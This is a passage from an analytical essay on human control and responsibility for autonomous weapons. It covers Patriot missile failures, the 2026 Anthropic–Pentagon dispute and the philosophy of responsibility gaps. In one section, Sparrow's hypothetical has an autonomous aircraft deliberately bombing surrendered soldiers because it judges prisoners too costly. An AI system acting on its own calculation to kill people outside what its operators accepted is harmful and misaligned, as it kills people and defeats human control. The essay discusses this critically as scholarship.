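In *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014), Jan van Leeuwen suggests that the method may need annotations, which stay outside the formal level and specify the perspective to take. An annotation for the munition might be that "military" refers to the radar's model, not its current user.

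The team would then have to verify and validate the document, terms Floridi borrows from computing. Verification checks that each step of development satisfies the requirements set by earlier steps, and validation checks that the result meets its operational goals. A munition that never attacks below a score of 0.9 passes verification against that requirement, but it can still fail validation if the commander's area contains radars that the testers left out.

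### Two stages run by different people

Umbrello's practical proposals fit better with a reading in which the two levels are stages in a weapon's life, run by different organisations, and coupling means passing information and authority between them. He wants planners to join design teams and armed forces to work more closely with industry. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) similarly distinguishes "control-by-design" from a person's ability to stop an attack directly, and treats design as one stage in a weapon's life.

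A small unit that builds and flies its own armed drones shows how the readings differ. The same soldiers write the software, plan the flights and launch the drones, so no information or authority has to pass between organisations. But they still need to know how a drone's scores relate to the objects it will encounter, and they may be wrong about that. Conversely, a manufacturer's testers and an air force's planners belong to different organisations and work at different stages, but both may use the same observable, the number of mistaken attacks on civilian radars.

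Authority matters on the stage reading because information alone does not change anything. If an engineer discovers that a software update has raised the munition's error rate from 0.005 to 0.03, the engineer can warn the air force, but officers may keep launching the munition unless somebody has the power to suspend it. Roff considers authority and its delegation crucial to the debate about autonomous weapons. She draws on a distinction in American military doctrine between positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised instructions, and negative control, which prevents unauthorised use. For the munition, positive control would include making sure that a smaller search area takes effect in its software, and negative control would include preventing anyone from lowering the threshold without permission.

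This reading therefore requires contracts, job descriptions and records:

- The contract obliges the maker to report errors that it discovers after delivery.
- A named officer can suspend the munition, and a named engineer can recommend it.
- The air force records which software version is on each munition and who approved its threshold.
- Officers train with the version they will use, because sending them a manual does not ensure that they understand it.

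A weapon that learns in use is hard to fit into these stages because its design keeps changing while officers operate it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), which uses Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction, asks whether an agent could change its own programming so much that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour.

The stage reading is probably closer to what Umbrello meant, but the other reading identifies what the people at each stage need to tell one another. The information they pass on helps only if it includes the relation between the two levels, so someone has to state that relation and then share it.

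### Divisions by time and institution

Both readings keep Umbrello's two levels, but other writers divide control differently. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing identified three levels of meaningful human control: before, during and after a war. Roff says they are nested, although not in Floridi's sense, since an account of what people do after a war is not a more detailed account of what they did before it. She stresses that control consists of the rules and processes people create to manage war. It does not require physical control of a weapon, which she thinks nobody has ever had once a weapon is released.

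These layers show that design and operations can overlap in time. Officers write doctrine and train in peacetime, before there is any mission to plan, and engineers may rewrite a munition's software in the middle of a war because the enemy has changed its radars. There may be time for a lengthy legal review before a war, but not between two nights of air raids. The last layer also includes investigations, which have no clear place in Umbrello's two levels. An inquiry into a strike could improve both the planning of the next mission and the design of the next weapon, but it is not part of either.

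Ilse Verdiesen's oversight framework divides control by both time and institution. Its technical layer covers the weapon, its socio-technical layer covers the people who work with it, and its governance layer covers the institutions that supervise them. Each layer has three phases, before, during and after the weapon's deployment, which makes nine blocks. Verdiesen filled them with the instruments that apply to Dutch forces using existing weapons:

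| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Military targeting process | Report to parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller, who controls the release of weapons | After-action report, which goes to the public prosecution office |
| Technical | Setting for how much control a weapon needs | Feedback that guides some missiles | Assessment of the damage |

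Verdiesen finds two gaps when applying the framework to autonomous weapons. In the middle block, nobody controls the particular actions the weapon takes to reach its goal. In the block above, the targeting process continues, but no independent institution monitors the weapon while it operates. Closer cooperation between planners and engineers would not fill the second gap, because both groups have an interest in the weapon's success.

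The layers also show where lessons get lost. Dutch forces can change their rules of engagement in response to after-action reports, because the military can influence both. But lessons from the national review of a mission often fail to reach the next mandate, partly because the UN or NATO writes it.

Verdiesen objects that Umbrello's two levels belong to the socio-technical layer and disregard governance. This is a little harsh, because Umbrello includes policymakers and states among the agents who may have control, though he gives them no particular task. Verdiesen's framework has its own weakness, which is that it has no separate column for design. Its phase before deployment covers both the threshold a programmer chose years earlier and the search area an officer enters on the morning of the launch, whereas Umbrello's division separates these decisions.

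## What happens when design and operation come apart?

In two wars against Iraq, the US Army used its Patriot air-defence missiles in conditions the engineers had not designed them for. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 soldiers. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot crew can choose between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system works as an autonomous weapon, firing unless an operator stops it.

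### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

Patriot's designers planned for a war in Europe. They expected crews to shoot at Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to operate in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, describes these assumptions. In the Gulf War, crews shot at Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about Mach 5, and generally stayed in fixed positions beside whatever they were defending.

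Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be next and marks out a small region there, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system tracks it as a Scud. The radar filters out everything outside the gate.

The prediction depends on the Scud's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that it used 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was:

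360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO calculated how far the gate would move:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which happens after only about 20 hours.

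The rounding error should have been harmless if the software had converted every clock time the same way. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and when both times have the same proportional error, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. For pulses a second apart, about a millionth of a second would remain. Skeel found that programmers adapting the software to faster targets had added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but not in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

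The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, while American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared these could cause an unexpected shutdown. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent in eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to calculate this. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time.

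Officials nevertheless corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a software change was on its way. They did not say how long was too long, because they assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. A crew could have removed the error by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

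By 25 February, Alpha Battery, which protected the Dhahran air base, had been running for over 100 hours. When a Scud approached, the radar searched in the wrong place and the battery did not fire. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The corrected software arrived the next day, after delays in arranging wartime transport.

A correct clock might not have saved them, because, as Skeel noted, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds. But because of the clock error, the battery did not try to intercept the missile.

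### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. Their system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It got no reply, so the crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

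The British Ministry of Defence published the RAF inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming down to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

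The inquiry found several other contributory factors:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery could check an encrypted IFF code, but it did not have the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked a wide picture of the air traffic.
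- The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. Both countries' investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and the American investigators found that they had fired to protect themselves (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

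The time pressure that Sharkey blamed certainly mattered here, but the crew also saw a wrong classification and had little information to question it with.

Commanders then ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. Interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the crews should prepare. But their batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White.

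Official accounts of this shooting are less clear. According to a Central Command summary in a newspaper article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, a battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and the air-defence headquarters then wrongly designated its path as a missile track.

The Defense Science Board (2005) considered the whole campaign, in which Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board thought a largely automatic system with trusting operators would be necessary against a heavy missile attack, but that such a system was a poor match for a war with over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

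Even a very low error rate is dangerous in such a crowded sky. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, two mistaken shootings would be one error per million. Before the war, testers would have needed about three million independent trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low.

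Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts three "friendly fire" incidents among 12 Patriot engagements in the war, while Hawley counts two among 11. Ding includes a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the jet's pilot fired at the battery, without hurting anyone.

### How the gap opens

At Dhahran, the crew used the weapon outside the conditions its designers had assumed. Nothing broke, and the software ran as written. The same rounding error would have moved the gate by only a few tens of metres during the short stays the designers expected.

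Patriot's automatic mode also came from a different setting. An engineer told Hawley that the manufacturer had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that would have intercepted nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer could take control of the battle because its users would have accepted very high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. After crews used the mode against Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on it.

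The Tornado case shows how an intention can get lost when engineers translate it into measurable criteria. The Army wanted its crews to be able to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but the software could check only for features such as a certain flight profile and a missing IFF reply. Broad criteria are more likely to catch an unfamiliar missile, but also more likely to classify an aircraft as a missile. How broad they should be depends on which missiles the enemy has and how many friendly aircraft are nearby, which planners know better than programmers. The missing reply was also an unreliable sign of a missile, because a friendly aircraft with a power failure doesn't reply either.

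Sometimes the makers or testers know about a limit but the users do not. The officials in Huntsville knew that long running times shifted the gate, but the crews at Dhahran received no usable figure for how long was too long. Ding cites a similar finding by Paul Scharre about 2003. Operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in the operators' training.

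Users' knowledge may also fail to reach the makers. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The engagement was not autonomous, because people decided to fire, but their information came from the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, yet the crew reported that it was descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had pressed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to calculate this themselves during combat from readings taken at different times. Jaffe recalled that Navy reviewers of the software specification came for a single meeting of a few hours.

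Programmers can also create a gap between design and operation by updating a weapon after its approval. Skeel attributes the fatal error at Dhahran to an improvement that programmers had made in only some of the necessary places. They changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and crews had to shut a battery down for at least one to two hours to install each change. A crew that knew an earlier version well could not assume that the next would behave the same way. A weapon that learned during use might change even more often, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. The Patriot cases offer no evidence on that, because people made all the changes.

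### Weapons in use in 2025 and 2026

No government appears to have published an investigation of comparable detail into a strike by an autonomous weapon in 2025 or 2026. Armed forces have weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The advocacy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and munitions like the Harpy. But a weapon that can attack by itself did not necessarily do so in a particular strike, since Patriot crews, for example, can switch between modes.

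An investigator would need to know which mode the weapon was in, whether a person had already chosen the target, what target profile the weapon was using and which version of the software it carried. The investigator may be unable to learn any of this from wreckage alone. In the Tornado investigation, the RAF had the aircraft's data recorder, witness statements from both countries and the cooperation of the army that had fired the missile. An investigator looking into a strike by an enemy would probably have much less.

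Official findings can also be delayed or classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot study because the full report is classified. Findings about strikes in 2026 may therefore still be unfinished or secret.

More is public about software that supports people's decisions. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relays a Washington Post report that American forces were using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to support their bombing campaign in Iran. That does not show that Claude selected and engaged targets, or what part it had in any strike. Such software may influence what planners choose to attack, as Ekelhof warned, but that is a different problem from a weapon attacking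 an object nobody chose.

It is therefore not publicly known how often autonomous weapons in current wars hit the wrong object, or how many of those mistakes come from a mismatch between design and use. It is also not known whether these weapons hit the wrong object more or less often than crews would in the same conditions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

For much of 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disputed who may limit the military use of an AI model. During negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using Claude for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor. In February, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage.

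According to the Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates people's rights. The Pentagon's position is that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. The Justice Department added that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon uncertain about how it could use Claude, and might disable military systems during operations.

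In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one of the two designations illegal, finding that the government had punished a critic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might well have "noble intentions", but held that the designation did not require a bad motive. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted under the contract. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

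Here, different parties hold design and operational control, although the case concerns uses that a developer refused in advance rather than a weapon that failed. Umbrello's proposal that planners should join design teams depends on both sides wanting to build the weapon, so it helps less when the developer refuses to take part.

The company's two objections would also need different treatment. Whether a model is reliable enough for a particular weapon is partly a question for testers, and Umbrello wants engineers to pass doubts like the company's on to planners. If the Pentagon disagreed, the two sides could agree on a test, although they might still dispute the acceptable error rate. The objection to domestic surveillance is about rights, so a better model would not remove it.

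The Pentagon has a legitimate concern about relying on software whose behaviour a company can change. The Dhahran crew did not understand how outsiders had altered the computer it relied on, and a commander might be in a similar position if a developer changed a model during a war. A contract could reduce this risk by fixing the model's version and requiring notice of any change. But a ministry that can remove any limit a developer sets can remove those that reflect real defects, so the contract would still have to specify who makes the final decision about limits.

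### What better coupling would have caught

Dhahran is the clearest case for coupling design and operational control. The crew needed only an instruction to restart the system at least every 20 hours. The Project Office had the data to write it two weeks before the attack, and crews could have followed it without new equipment. If officials had asked how long batteries were running, they would have learned that they were wrong to assume short periods. Either the instruction or the question might have been enough to prevent the failure.

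Coupling would probably have helped the Tornado too. Planners could have told engineers which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and which route friendly aircraft would take home. Engineers could then have tightened the criteria, though this would have increased the risk of missing an unexpected type of missile. The crews' trainers should also have received the results of the operational tests, so that crews might have practised recognising a descending aircraft that the software had misclassified.

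In the F/A-18 case, commanders had added a safeguard to a mode that Hawley describes as mostly "all-or-none". An engineer who knew the system could have pointed out that making a launcher ready in automatic mode amounted to ordering it to fire. The false track would have been harder to anticipate. Ding reports that such tracks could appear when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, and he accepts that developers would have struggled to discover this. Testing several batteries side by side might have revealed it, but only if someone had thought to do so.

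Some failures persisted even though the right people had been told. Training exercises had shown that the encrypted IFF performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. In 1992, Hawley had urged caution about automatic mode in conversations with Patriot's developers and in an unpublished paper. After the 2003 shootings, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Someone needed the authority and money to fix the problems, or to restrict the weapon until others fixed them. Meetings between planners and engineers would have added little.

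Such restrictions can also weaken the defence against real attacks. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that war, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley considered it lucky that Iraq launched no more of them.

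Coupling also would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder or delivered the battery's missing communications equipment. Armed forces need backups for failures like these, and some backups can work even when nobody knows in advance which part will fail. For example, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft.

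ARI wants independent scrutiny to start earlier, with certification of a system before the government awards a contract. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot's automatic mode supports this, since the Army was still struggling with a choice made decades before. But some faults can be fixed quickly, as when officials released a correction for the clock error five days after the Israeli data arrived. Certification before the contract would also have missed that error, because programmers introduced it later, while adapting the system to engage targets that the original designers had not planned for.

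Ding traces many of these problems to "waterfall" development, in which a contractor specifies, designs, builds and tests a system in sequence and users comment mainly at the end, when changes are expensive. He cites a study of military aviation accidents, which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made in the concept stage. He contrasts this approach with Kessel Run, a US Air Force unit that develops software with regular feedback from its users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the unit's flight-planning program had trouble handling the number of flights, and the team made several fixes within 12 hours while consulting the program's users.

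Ding's comparison is suggestive, but he acknowledges that it rests on one mission and that a mistake in planning flights has different consequences from a mistaken missile launch. He also compares three accidents with one success, which cannot show how often each way of developing software leads to accidents. The process he blames for the 2003 shootings also produced the Patriots that engaged all nine Iraqi missiles.

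## Does coupling leave someone responsible when the weapon does wrong?

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a wrong and no person can fairly be blamed for it. Umbrello thinks coupling closes such gaps for autonomous weapons, because investigators can trace a wrongful death to the people who planned the mission or to those who designed and chose the weapon. His answer works best for a weapon with fixed software and known error rates, and less well when many people each know a little about the weapon or when nobody could have foreseen the accident.

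### The argument for a gap

People ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer, as Matthias explained in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The operator is responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. This division is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so takes over control of it from the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is solely responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

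A machine that learns during use has no fixed specification. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that records how each kind of terrain looks and how hard it was to cross, then uses those records to steer. If it drives into a hole, the operator can reply that they gave no such command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and the rover relied on experience it gained on Mars. Programmers cannot remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

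The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Its sensors and orders contained no mistake. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Together, Matthias and Sparrow give the following argument:

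1. Armed forces may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. People can justly bear responsibility for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control.
3. When a weapon makes its own choices and nobody can predict them, neither its makers nor its commanders have enough.
4. The weapon cannot bear responsibility either, because nobody can punish it.
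5. Armed forces may therefore not use such a weapon.

Sparrow gave two reasons for requiring that a person be responsible. The first is that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The second is that courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute.

Sparrow thought that makers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility to whoever deploys it despite them. Blaming the makers for the choices of a truly autonomous machine would, in his view, be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. A commander's position is harder to judge. One comparison is with an officer who fires artillery, knowing that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow accepted this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but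 not for weapons that really choose their targets. He compared those to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too young to bear the blame.

The radar-hunting munition is much closer to artillery than to a child soldier. It has no reasons of its own and attacks whatever matches its target profile. Sparrow himself wrote that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. Matthias's version challenges present weapons more seriously, because it requires only that people cannot predict the machine's behaviour.

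### Umbrello's civilian-death case

Umbrello considers the objection that an autonomous weapon might kill civilians, beginning with a civilian killed inside the envelope that planners set before launch. If the planners estimated the likely civilian harm and properly judged it proportionate, a death within that estimate traces back to their briefing, because they accepted that the weapon might cause it.

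If the weapon kills disproportionately, beyond the harm that planners accepted, Umbrello treats this as recalcitrance. Investigators then examine the weapon's design and use to find out whether it was as responsive as possible to the relevant people's intentions. A weapon that fails this test was not under meaningful human control (the printed paper omits the "not"), so the designers may be to blame for building it badly and the commanders for choosing it.

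Even with the correction, Umbrello doesn't explain who is responsible if investigators find that the weapon was as responsive as anyone could make it and still killed too many civilians. He also assumes that any victim must be inside the envelope, which is false if a software error sends the munition outside it.

His answer is close to the traditional division of responsibility that Matthias described, except that the planners' estimate replaces the operating manual. Planners are responsible for what they accepted, and designers for departures from it, though commanders share the blame if they chose an unfit weapon. This division is reasonable if the estimate describes the weapon's behaviour well, but an estimate of deaths alone does not.

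In the earlier example of the munition that passes eight civilian radars, the expected number of deaths from mistaken attacks was 0.16. About 96 flights in 100 will kill nobody by mistake, and about four will kill four people each. The weapon is then making mistakes at exactly the rate its testers reported, even though four deaths are 25 times the estimate and look like recalcitrance. The planners accepted that risk and should answer for it.

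A death toll can match the planners' estimate even when nobody accepted those deaths. For example, planners might accept two deaths in a house beside an air-defence battery, but the munition hits a weather station instead and kills its two staff. Investigators therefore have to compare the strike with the targets and error rates that planners approved, as well as count the dead.

### One person or a whole armed force?

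The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for it. But coupling involves many people. Testers know the error rate, intelligence staff know which radars are in the area, and the commander knows why the battery matters. If each of them knows only their own part, nobody satisfies the condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that large organisations had this "problem of many hands" long before artificial intelligence.

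Coupling can avoid the problem if the information reaches one person who has the time and training to put it together. The commander needs to know the munition's error rate, which radars the testers tried and which radars it will encounter, but does not need to read its code. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" that could serve this purpose. It would resemble the directives in which patients record their medical wishes before they lose the ability to decide. Decision-makers would work with a weapon in development, simulations and exercises, then authorise its future actions without the time pressure of battle.

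A signed directive would identify someone to question after a wrongful strike, but it would not prove that the person had understood the weapon. Umbrello himself warns that a commander with a kill switch may have no idea why a weapon behaves as it does. He suggests that designers, programmers, the military institution or even the state may then be the ones who understand the weapon and have meaningful control over it.

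An armed force can hold the knowledge collectively, in that its files contain every relevant figure. It can also explain a strike, compensate families and withdraw a weapon. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires a human being, so it fails if no member of the force could be expected to put together the answer from the files. Umbrello could rely on the armed force as a whole only by revising the condition, which he does not argue for.

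Nobody can imprison an armed force either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow a description of bureaucracies and companies as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick". Each member may deserve some blame, but perhaps only a little. For example, a tester might skip one type of radar to meet a deadline, an editor might cut a warning from the manual, and a staff officer might not ask what is missing. Investigators of the 2003 Tornado shooting found many contributory failures, but also that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

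The opposite danger is that whoever was nearest takes all the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian while driving itself, after its sensing system failed. The legal process relied on a narrow idea of control and focused on the operator in the car. With a weapon, the nearest person is likely to be the officer who pressed the launch button.

Armed forces could make blame fairer by assigning specific duties in advance. If a named officer must compare the testers' list of radars with the radars in the search area and fails to do so, that officer is to blame for the omission but need not be blamed for the whole strike. A tester who hid a bad result would still be to blame for hiding it.

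### Accidents that nobody could foresee

Devitt states the usual view that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. This does not excuse an officer who knows that the munition wrongly attacks one civilian radar in 200, because the officer can foresee that it may hit one, even without knowing which. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly think a properly trained commander can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that then kills innocent civilians.

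Coupling removes some excuses. Once engineers tell planners about a limit, the planners cannot plead ignorance of it. If planners tell engineers that the munition will fly near airports, the engineers cannot claim they never expected it to meet an airport radar.

Some accidents will still be nobody's fault. For example, two pieces of equipment might interfere with each other in a way that careful testers had no reason to check for. Matthias observed that societies already accept such cases outside war. If a remotely driven Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible, and the public bears the loss.

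Sparrow accepted that such accidents also happen in war. He objected to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find a responsible person. Coupling can answer this objection without leaving someone responsible for every accident, if the unforeseeable ones are rare. They are likely to be rarer with a munition whose software is fixed than with one that keeps learning, because what engineers tell planners about a learning weapon soon goes out of date.

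### Four kinds of gap

Blame is one of four kinds of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. Each can be missing when people use artificial intelligence. The table applies all four to the radar-hunting munition.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | Example | Does coupling narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Many small mistakes lead to a strike on an airport | Partly |
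| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The commander cannot tell a colleague why the munition chose the airport | Partly |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | A minister cannot tell parliament how the munition selects targets | Very little |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | An engineer thinks that civilian harm is only the planners' concern | Yes, the most |

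Coupling probably strengthens active responsibility most, because it asks engineers to think about the people near the target while they can still change the weapon. But knowing about a duty does not ensure that people fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe military personnel who know they must use a weapon lawfully, yet use it unlawfully because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from superiors. Exchanging information with engineers may improve the training, but it does not make orders easier to refuse.

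Coupling also improves moral accountability by making planners and engineers explain their choices to each other, but it cannot help them explain a decision by learned software that none of them understands. Its main effect on culpability is to stop people from using ignorance of known limits as an excuse. Small faults by many people may still add up to a serious wrong for which no one is seriously guilty.

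Public accountability could even get worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research on government offices where computer systems moved discretion from the officials who met citizens to programmers and data analysts. Many of these specialists worked for private companies, and outsiders rarely saw their work. The closer partnership Umbrello proposes between armed forces and industry could have the same effect, and military secrecy would add to it. Planners and engineers could understand each other well while parliament remained uninformed, which is one reason for the separate layer of governance that Verdiesen wants.

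### Is there a special gap at all?

Some philosophers doubt that autonomous machines create a new problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such machines to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although everyone involved took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. On this view, people can accept similar failures by machines if engineers reduce the risk as far as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it.

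Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for artificial intelligence, and that it would be dangerous to let engineers decide alone. Courts, for example, used to defer to doctors on what counted as careful treatment but later became less willing to. Weapons raise a further difficulty because civilians near a target bear much of the risk of an attack and may gain nothing from it, whereas people who cross a bridge benefit from it.

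Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that the weapon executes a process and decides nothing, and that the person who deployed it remains responsible for whatever results. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air cannot control where the bullets land, but still controls the rifle and is using it negligently. Likewise, if a soldier sends out an anti-tank weapon that may mistake bulldozers for tanks, a strike on a bulldozer results from the soldier's choice.

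This seems right for a soldier who knows about the bulldozers. Wood requires deployers to understand their weapons well enough to foresee the likely results, so his argument depends on something like coupling to give them that knowledge. He also rules out weapons that learn during a mission, which avoids Matthias's hardest case without solving it.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that there are too many responsible people, not too few. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver dismissed the death as bad luck. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they took every reasonable precaution. They owe the victims an explanation, an acknowledgement of their part and sometimes an apology, but they do not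 necessarily deserve blame.

If software drives the lorry, the answerable people may include programmers, testers, regulators and users. For the munition, the list would also include planners and commanders. Kiener acknowledges that having so many answerable people is hard to manage in practice. Each of them can send the grieving family to somebody else. Coupling could help by leaving a record of who contributed what.

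The disagreement with Sparrow is about what the dead and their families are owed. If they are owed an honest explanation from someone involved, a coupled armed force can provide one even after an accident nobody could foresee. But The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes Sparrow's worry as the lack of an "appropriate subject of punishment", and an explanation does not provide one. Requiring a punishable person for every wrongful death seems too demanding, since armed forces cannot meet that standard with ordinary weapons either. A more reasonable requirement is that investigators can identify anyone who was reckless or dishonest.

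### Commanders, designers and states in law

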